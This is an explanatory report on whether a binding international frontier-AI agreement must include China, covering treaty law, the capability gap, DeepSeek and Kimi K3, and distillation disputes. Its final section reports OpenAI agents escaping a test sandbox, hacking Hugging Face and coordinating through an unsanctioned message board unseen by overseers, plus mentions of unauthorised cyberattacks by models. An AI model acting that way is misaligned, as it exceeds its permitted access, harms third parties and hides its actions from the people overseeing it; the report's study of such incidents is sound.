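# Whether a binding international agreement on frontier AI must include China

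## The question and what a binding agreement on frontier AI would be

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work that produces the next ones. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work, and the Chinese companies trail by some months. During 2026, politicians, researchers and several heads of these companies called on governments to limit or slow that work, some of them by treaty. Whether such a treaty would have to include China is now one of the main disputes.

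The debate intensified on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking rival developers to slow down together so that safety work could catch up, a policy its supporters call pacing. Amodei wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. President Donald Trump rejected it, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and dismissing the companies' fears as a hoax.

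Members of Congress who oppose a slowdown also point to China. On 8 October Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, argued that a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind. "China's not going to stop," he told a technology conference, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who has introduced a bill requiring developers to keep a "kill switch" for dangerous systems, agreed that slowing was not an option.

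ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) argues the opposite. It says that much of Chinese developers' speed comes from following American developers closely, so they would have less to follow if the Americans slowed down. It concludes that the United States could regulate "on its own, without necessarily needing an agreement with China".

These two positions are more compatible than they sound. Guthrie was predicting what China will choose, while ChinaTalk was estimating how fast Chinese developers could go. Chinese developers might well refuse to stop and still take a long time to overtake anyone. How reassuring that is depends on what one fears from advanced AI.

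### The technology and the two risks

Developers train AI models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The computing power used, called "compute", is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, most treaty proposals include a training threshold, an amount of compute above which a training run would be forbidden or need approval. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and reports suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a ten-thousandfold range, so the choice of threshold strongly affects who would be bound.

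Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and some researchers want to revise it every couple of months. The great practical advantage of using compute is that chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can look for them and governments can block their sale.

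The finished model is a large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Some companies keep these on their own servers and sell access. Others, including most leading Chinese developers, publish them as open-weight models. Anyone can run or alter a copy, and no one can recall it. A treaty that took effect next year could stop a developer from publishing more, but it would not remove the copies already on people's computers.

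Proposals for an agreement mostly aim to prevent two kinds of harm. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do damage, such as by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Some fear "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", in the words of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Scholefield and colleagues cite. Others, including Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, think the risks are overblown.

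Small losses of control have already happened. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that frontier models have "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks". On 16 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. An unauthorised cyberattack is far less serious than human extinction, but it does show that a developer's intentions don't guarantee what its systems will do.

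Neither kind of harm would stay in the country where it began. A pathogen designed with an open-weight model would threaten people wherever it spread, whether the model's developer was in Hangzhou or San Francisco. Runaway software spreads faster than disease. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, cited a case in which OpenAI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. She warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

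A government that restrains its own companies is still exposed to accidents at companies elsewhere. How much the trailing state matters depends on whether the risk is misuse or loss of control. Being ahead gives the leading state little protection against misuse, since a model that can help make a weapon can still do so after a better one exists elsewhere. If loss of control comes from the most capable systems, the danger would probably come first from the leader's own laboratories, and from the trailing state's some months later.

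### What makes an agreement binding

A binding agreement is a treaty or similar instrument that creates obligations under international law, unlike a declaration or a voluntary pledge. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules for treaties, under which a state takes on its obligations in stages.

A state first signs a treaty, which commits it to rather little. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means roughly "signing is easy, keeping to it is harder", places this duty somewhere between a gesture and a full legal commitment. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound. Governments usually need domestic approval before ratifying; in the United States, that means two-thirds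 of the Senate. The treaty takes full effect only when it enters into force, after enough states have ratified it. The drafters decide how many, and they can also require ratification by particular states.

States can also leave a binding agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) sets out the default rules. A party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or with the consent of all the others. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do.

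Finke finds it hard to foresee what would trigger Article 62, but suggests one likely trigger is a non-party gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the parties. A treaty that deliberately starts without China would have trouble relying on Article 62 in that case, because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and they would already foresee that China may catch up. Its drafters would do better to include an explicit exit clause.

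Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving the treaty. Finke considers a departing state that was well behind, has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so that much notice would let the other parties start responding before the departing state caught up. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

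An agreement can be binding without being enforced. Finke argues that unless the parties can physically switch off one another's computing, a great power would comply mainly to avoid damaging its reputation. The United Nations does not regard North Korea's announced withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

### What governments have agreed so far

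The only existing AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The convention sets no training threshold and no limit on how capable a model may become. Article 3 puts national defence outside its scope and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could itself interfere with human rights or democracy. Most of a frontier laboratory's work before release falls under that last exemption. The convention comes closest to restricting AI by requiring each party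 to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. It covers private companies loosely, since each party chooses how to address the risks they create. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effect.

The convention is also not in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed only one ratification as of 23 October 2026, by the European Union on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, three of them member states, the convention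 would take effect on 1 April 2027. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls this "expressive hard law", meaning that governments get credit for supporting a binding treaty while its mechanisms are not operating.

China has not signed the convention and is not eligible to, because signature is open only to Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that helped draft the text. Under Article 31, China could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and every party would have to consent. If the United States ratified, it could block the invitation on its own.

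Summit declarations, by contrast, include nearly everyone but are not binding. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU reached what the UK government (2023) called a world-first agreement on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* names "misuse and issues of control" among the dangers and encourages developers to be open about their plans for handling them, but does not oblige the signatories to require this.

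Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United States declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. In February 2026 both it and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* counts 91 countries and organisations that eventually endorsed it. The day before the declaration came out, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for 'safe, reliable and robust AI'*. Washington did both within two days, which suggests that an endorsement commits a country to little. The next summit is in Geneva in June 2027.

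The AI accord that Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary, and no other government is part of it.

No binding agreement on frontier AI exists, with or without China. Some governments want one. In November 2026 the European Parliament called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*), and the European Commission is pressing for global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The two countries that matter most are the United States and China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" between them are probably out of reach for now, even though they have agreed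 to a government dialogue on AI.

### Three readings of "must include China"

People who say that an agreement must include China can mean different things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

People who say a binding agreement must include China may mean that it cannot start without China, because the United States would refuse limits that China had not accepted too. This political claim could be true even if the United States refused because it was wrong about what Chinese developers can do. Drafters could write this condition into a treaty by having it enter into force only after China ratifies it.

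Or they may mean that an agreement could start among other states but could not last, or could not do its job, without China. Parties might leave as a non-party caught up with them, or dangerous models might spread from outside even while the parties complied. The main question on this view is how long the agreement would work without China, so someone who holds it can still favour starting at once if that would be long enough to be useful. The answer may also differ by risk, since a published Chinese model could defeat a treaty against misuse well before China overtook anyone.

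Another possible view is that China must be held to the limits but need not sign the treaty. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so something else would have to limit China's AI development. Other governments could withhold chips, or China could restrain its own developers. The second is close to what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks because it thinks doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan points out that China already has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, though the early ones aimed mainly at controlling information online.

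Guthrie's remark that China is not going to stop fits all three. It can be a reason for Washington not to sign, a prediction that a treaty without China would fail, or an argument for tighter chip controls. ChinaTalk's reply mainly disputes the idea that nothing can start without China. A reader could accept all of it and still expect an American slowdown to need Chinese cooperation eventually.

Each case in the wider dispute bears on at least one of these readings. The gap between American and Chinese models, and what keeps it from growing, help determine how long an agreement could last without China. Chip controls test whether anyone can hold a non-party to a limit. Past treaties that began without a major power are evidence about whether an agreement could start without China and whether it could last. The talks between Washington and Beijing bear most directly on whether China would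 sign.

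## How far Chinese models trail and why they cost less: DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Published estimates of how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones in 2026 range from about five weeks to about a year. The estimates differ largely because researchers chose different tests, dates and models to compare.

### Turning test scores into months

Researchers usually measure the capability gap in time. They take the best Chinese model's score and find when an American model first reached it. The gap is the time since then.

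Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). It calculated the gap for every day from 2023 to about the end of 2025 on which it had scores from both countries. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. American developers made every model at the frontier throughout the period.

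For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. This is a fair stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. From 1 January to 28 May, the open models trailed by four months on average. That figure uses a lenient rule, under which an open model had caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average gap was six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to achieve.

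Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different measure, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had 337.

Leaving the 368 aside, the lag implied by these scores runs from the release of the first closed model on public sale that scored at least 337. That was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December, although neither the Chinese model nor its score had changed. It will keep growing by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it will drop. Any single figure therefore depends a good deal on the day of measurement, which is a reason to prefer averages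 like Epoch AI's.

Gaps expressed as percentages are even less reliable. K3.1 Pro scored 8% below Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index. On Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index, the same two models scored 47 and 65, a difference of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Bloomberg Intelligence, using a third benchmark, LiveBench, put the gap between the US and China at only 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported. The indexes use different scales, and none of their scores converts directly into months.

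### The US government's tests

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. It found the model roughly level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own published results put the model level with American models that were only about two months old.

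CAISI estimates the ability of AI models with a method from exam design. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together to the full table of successes and failures, giving equal weight to five subject areas, then scales the abilities so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten.

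The size of the gap varied greatly by test. These are some of CAISI's results, as the share of tasks each model solved:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 71% |
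| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 74% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 99% |

V4 Pro was more than 30 points behind on the top three tests, which DeepSeek's report did not include, and within seven points on the other four. The gap is smaller on those four partly because a test cannot separate good models from better ones once they all score above 90%. Another likely reason is that developers can train models on public test questions, either deliberately or because the questions end up in the training data. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in American leadership, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

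CAISI reported a similar pattern in July for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on 16 June. Z.ai described the model as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, the model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. In hacking skill it matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months old.

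*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones on narrow cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on long, multi-step attacks. The gap relevant to misuse may therefore be shorter than the general one.

The best American models are still ahead at the top end. In July the two governments' institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated break-in to a company network that takes 32 steps. On average, K3 got to step 17 and the best American models got to between steps 28 and 29. In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

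### Why estimates for one model disagree

Estimates of how far Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, trails US models depend heavily on the tests used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), calculates the lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, which puts it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary Epoch Capabilities Index score, it fell between two OpenAI models from February and March, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Raschka puts the lag at 95 days, measured to 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights. Measured to the announcement, it would be 84 days.

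scaling01 explains the difference by what the tests reward. More than half the weight of the Intelligence Index goes to tasks in which a model works as an agent and to fairly short programming jobs. K3 was very good at both. It was much weaker at hard mathematics, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months its senior. So scaling01 treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch AI's index as a measure of general ability. On that reading both results can be right. A business choosing a model for routine work would have found K3 almost level with the American ones in July, while a government worried about the most advanced systems had a few months' more margin.

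All these figures compare publicly available models, but companies often have stronger ones they have not released. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although it is uncertain whether this was the same version that Anthropic announced to selected partners on 7 April. Fable 5, which scores about the same, went on general sale on 9 June, 105 days after staff first used Mythos Preview. If the February and April versions were the same, the public comparison left out up to three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so we can't add the whole delay to the gap. scaling01 suspects that American companies spend longer on safety testing before release, which would mean their unreleased models are further ahead of their public ones than Chinese developers' are.

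The figures so far measure the gap backward, as the time since the leader had the trailing model's present ability. The gap can also be measured forward, as the time the trailing developer will need to reach the leader's present ability. By extending the trend of Chinese scores, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave a little under nine months. This longer, forward gap would matter to parties to an agreement that stopped development at a given level. However, the estimates assume that Chinese progress keeps its pace, and it might slow without an advancing leader to follow.

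The highest estimates mix measurement with forecasting. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. It started from a September estimate by the software organisation Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and assumed that tighter chip rules and stronger defences against copying would widen the gap, but it did not explain how it reached nine. The only measured gap it cited was Epoch AI's finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated three to 12 months in a report that appeared in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) (roughly, "a hawkish US report makes a rare admission of losses on two fronts").

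It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 at building the visible parts of websites. K3 ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index that month, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models.

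*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes such swings as a cycle. A leading company finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, and then competitors work out what it did and catch up. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and models that act as agents. With each new era, the time open models took to match its first closed model fell by about half. But by the time they match it, the leaders have usually moved further ahead. On broad tests, most measurements of the lag in 2026 still fall between four and eight months.

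### DeepSeek and the six-million-dollar figure

Chinese developers have reached these levels with much less money. The best-known example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3.

The famous cost of about $6 million is for training V3. According to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, the training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final training run, including the main stage, in which the model learns to predict text, and the short later stages that teach it to follow instructions.

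DeepSeek pointed out that the $6 million figure left out earlier research and trial experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also left out salaries, the cost of serving users and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. The figure is based on a rental rate for chips, which spreads their price over many projects, whereas a company that owns its chips must pay for them up front. The $6 million is therefore the cost of one successful run, and comparing it with an American company's annual research budget, which also covers failures, makes DeepSeek look thriftier than it was.

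DeepSeek was still unusually efficient. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that Grok 3, which the American company xAI announced a month later, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶, nearly 90 times as much. The two models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index. The comparison somewhat overstates R1's efficiency, because reasoning at length raises a model's scores without much extra training compute. The estimate for Grok 3 is also less certain than the one for R1.

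The low compute also means that a treaty threshold could miss capable Chinese models. The highest training threshold among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed was 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, released in 2023, would have exceeded it at about 2.1 × 10²⁵. R1 would have fallen below it, as would Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026, which Epoch AI estimates used 5.8 × 10²⁴. Both Chinese models were much more capable than GPT-4.

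### How a follower keeps costs down

One saving comes from the design of the models. Most leading Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", in which much of the network is divided into many parts, called experts, and each piece of text goes to only a few of them. R1 had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion at a time, about 6%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Kimi K3 sends each piece of text through 16 of its 896 experts, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, which cites Moonshot's technical description. The amount of arithmetic depends mostly on the parts in use, so the developer gets much of the benefit of a very large model at the running cost of a smaller one. American companies use the technique too, as Meta did in its Llama 4 models, so it can't explain the whole difference in cost between the countries.

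Following a leader closely saves more. A leading company must pay for many failed experiments to find the few ideas that work. A follower can see from the leader's product that a certain ability is possible, and often roughly how the leader achieved it. OpenAI showed in 2024 that models could learn to reason at length. By Raschka's count, R1 arrived 130 days after the first closed model with an equal score. Knowing which ideas to try saves a lot because each large experiment ties up thousands of chips for weeks. The saving lasts only while another company is ahead.

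Publishing the weights also lowers costs, because other companies can run the model on their own chips. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has to pay for all the chips that answer users' questions. The American hosting company Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. Hosts that spent nothing on training can charge little more than their running costs. The think-tank report that Huxiu carried found Chinese models on sale for as little as one-seventeenth the price of comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

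A low price per token doesn't always make an answer cheap, because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job. CAISI compared the full cost of solving tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro and with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's earlier models lagged American ones on cost as well as performance. The advantage in real costs is therefore recent and much smaller than the headline prices suggest.

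### Distillation

Distillation is the most disputed way to follow stronger models. In its simplest form, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give the same answers. Otherwise, the developer would have to pay experts to write example answers, or use a lot of compute to have its own model attempt each problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeeded.

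A model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone, so many companies hide their models' full reasoning from users, but competitors have ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes DeepSeek prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. scaling01 points out that a trailing developer can also use the stronger model as a judge and train its own model towards the answers it rates highest.

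Distillation is not improper in itself. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and scaling01 thinks Anthropic probably made Fable 5 from Mythos Preview this way. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. According to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic counted more than 16 million interactions through roughly 24,000 fake accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, which had focused on programming, data analysis, using software tools and operating computers. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers by examining the records of DeepSeek's requests.

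This evidence is specific, but it comes from a competitor, and outsiders cannot check the records. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have since taken the same position, stating on 8 September that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation, Tom's Hardware reported.

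Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. scaling01 looked for its effect in the scores and found that, since some point between August and October 2025, Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. Distillation could explain that, but so could practice on public tests, the general ease of catching up, or the choice of the two fastest-growing Chinese developers for the comparison. In a diplomatic cable in April, the US State Department argued that distilled models match the originals on selected benchmarks without having their full performance. CAISI's results would fit that claim, since the Chinese models did best on the most familiar tests, but practice on those tests could also explain the results.

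### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model in the world when Moonshot announced it, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot reported that K3's overall scaling efficiency was about 2.5 times that of its previous generation, K2. It published the weights on 27 July, and the files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A model of that size needs a data centre or at least a rack of expensive chips, so few private individuals can run it.

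K3 was not especially cheap, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.74 and $3.48, so K3 was more than four times as expensive for output. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* draws a sharp contrast between the two companies' pricing and concludes that K3 "was not priced as a discount substitute". Axios put K3's cost at 40% below that of Claude Opus 4.8, which implies that Anthropic charged about $5 and $25. Moonshot evidently believed that customers would pay close to American prices for a model nearly as good as the American ones.

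Within a week, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made an accusation about K3. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," he wrote on 22 July, according to AsiaOne. He added that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions. Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesperson in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded", and China's foreign ministry objected to politicising technology.

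*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers were also sceptical, citing the lack of evidence and K3's own technical innovations. The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and the US government had Fable 5 temporarily withdrawn over security concerns about a month before the announcement. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, which are comparatively quick, but it is hard to see how they could have shaped the main training run of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. There is much less public evidence for the July accusation than Anthropic gave for its accusation in February. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot's earlier use of Claude, that could have helped K3 too.

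### Spending and revenue

American developers have far more revenue to spend than Chinese ones. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, its sales rate projected over a full year, at more than $65 billion in August 2026. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. If it doubled again in 2026, Anthropic would still earn about 300 times as much. Investors nevertheless valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, so they were paying for expected growth or for its importance to China.

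According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. If that pay ratio held for these two companies, DeepSeek's payroll would be about 1/160 of Anthropic's. But Qian also lists low pay among the reasons Chinese companies struggle to recruit researchers who work in the United States.

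Infrastructure spending is less unequal. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. A month earlier Microsoft had said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year, about four and a half times Alibaba's planned annual rate.

Chinese companies also struggle to earn money from their users. China has more than 1,100 language models, and their developers are in a price war, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in Mint. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao makes money, while DeepSeek and Tencent still offer theirs free. Robert Lea, the analyst, thinks China's AI industry might stay unprofitable until 2030. He expects companies to need mergers and steadier prices to become profitable.

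## Whether Chinese developers run the same risks

If Chinese models were safer than American ones as well as some months behind them, China would matter less to an agreement. People who want China bound by one doubt that Chinese models are safer. Chinese and American developers train their models in similar ways, so similar failures are likely. A dangerous ability that arrives months late is also still dangerous, especially in a model whose weights have been released and cannot be recalled.

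The reply is that the most capable systems at any given time are American, and some of them can be used only by their developer's staff. The most serious known case of AI agents escaping control happened at OpenAI. A treaty that bound only American companies would therefore cover the systems most likely to do something unprecedented.

This reply is much stronger for loss of control than for misuse, and the OpenAI case is the best evidence for it.

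### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, with some safeguards turned down, on systems it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models got past the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. It acknowledges that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

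Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to form their own view. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The account METR (2026) published on 26 August describes agents coordinating a hack over several days through a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. OpenAI did not realise at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It missed the attack even though it had designed the test itself and is one of the richest AI companies in the world.

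The investigators examined only part of what happened. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July, though METR says the work focused mostly on the final week. Readers depend on OpenAI's own 37-page report for most of what came before and after. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and check how often similar incidents had occurred during training.

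The known damage was limited. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign of changes to public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI tightened the security of its test environment, which it expects will slow its research. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited the incident when they introduced their kill-switch bill on 23 July.

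Anthropic disclosed a similar incident the same month. Both companies paused training on new models and largely restarted after strengthening their internal safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI. Neither company adopted a formal pause, although both said they favoured coordinated pacing.

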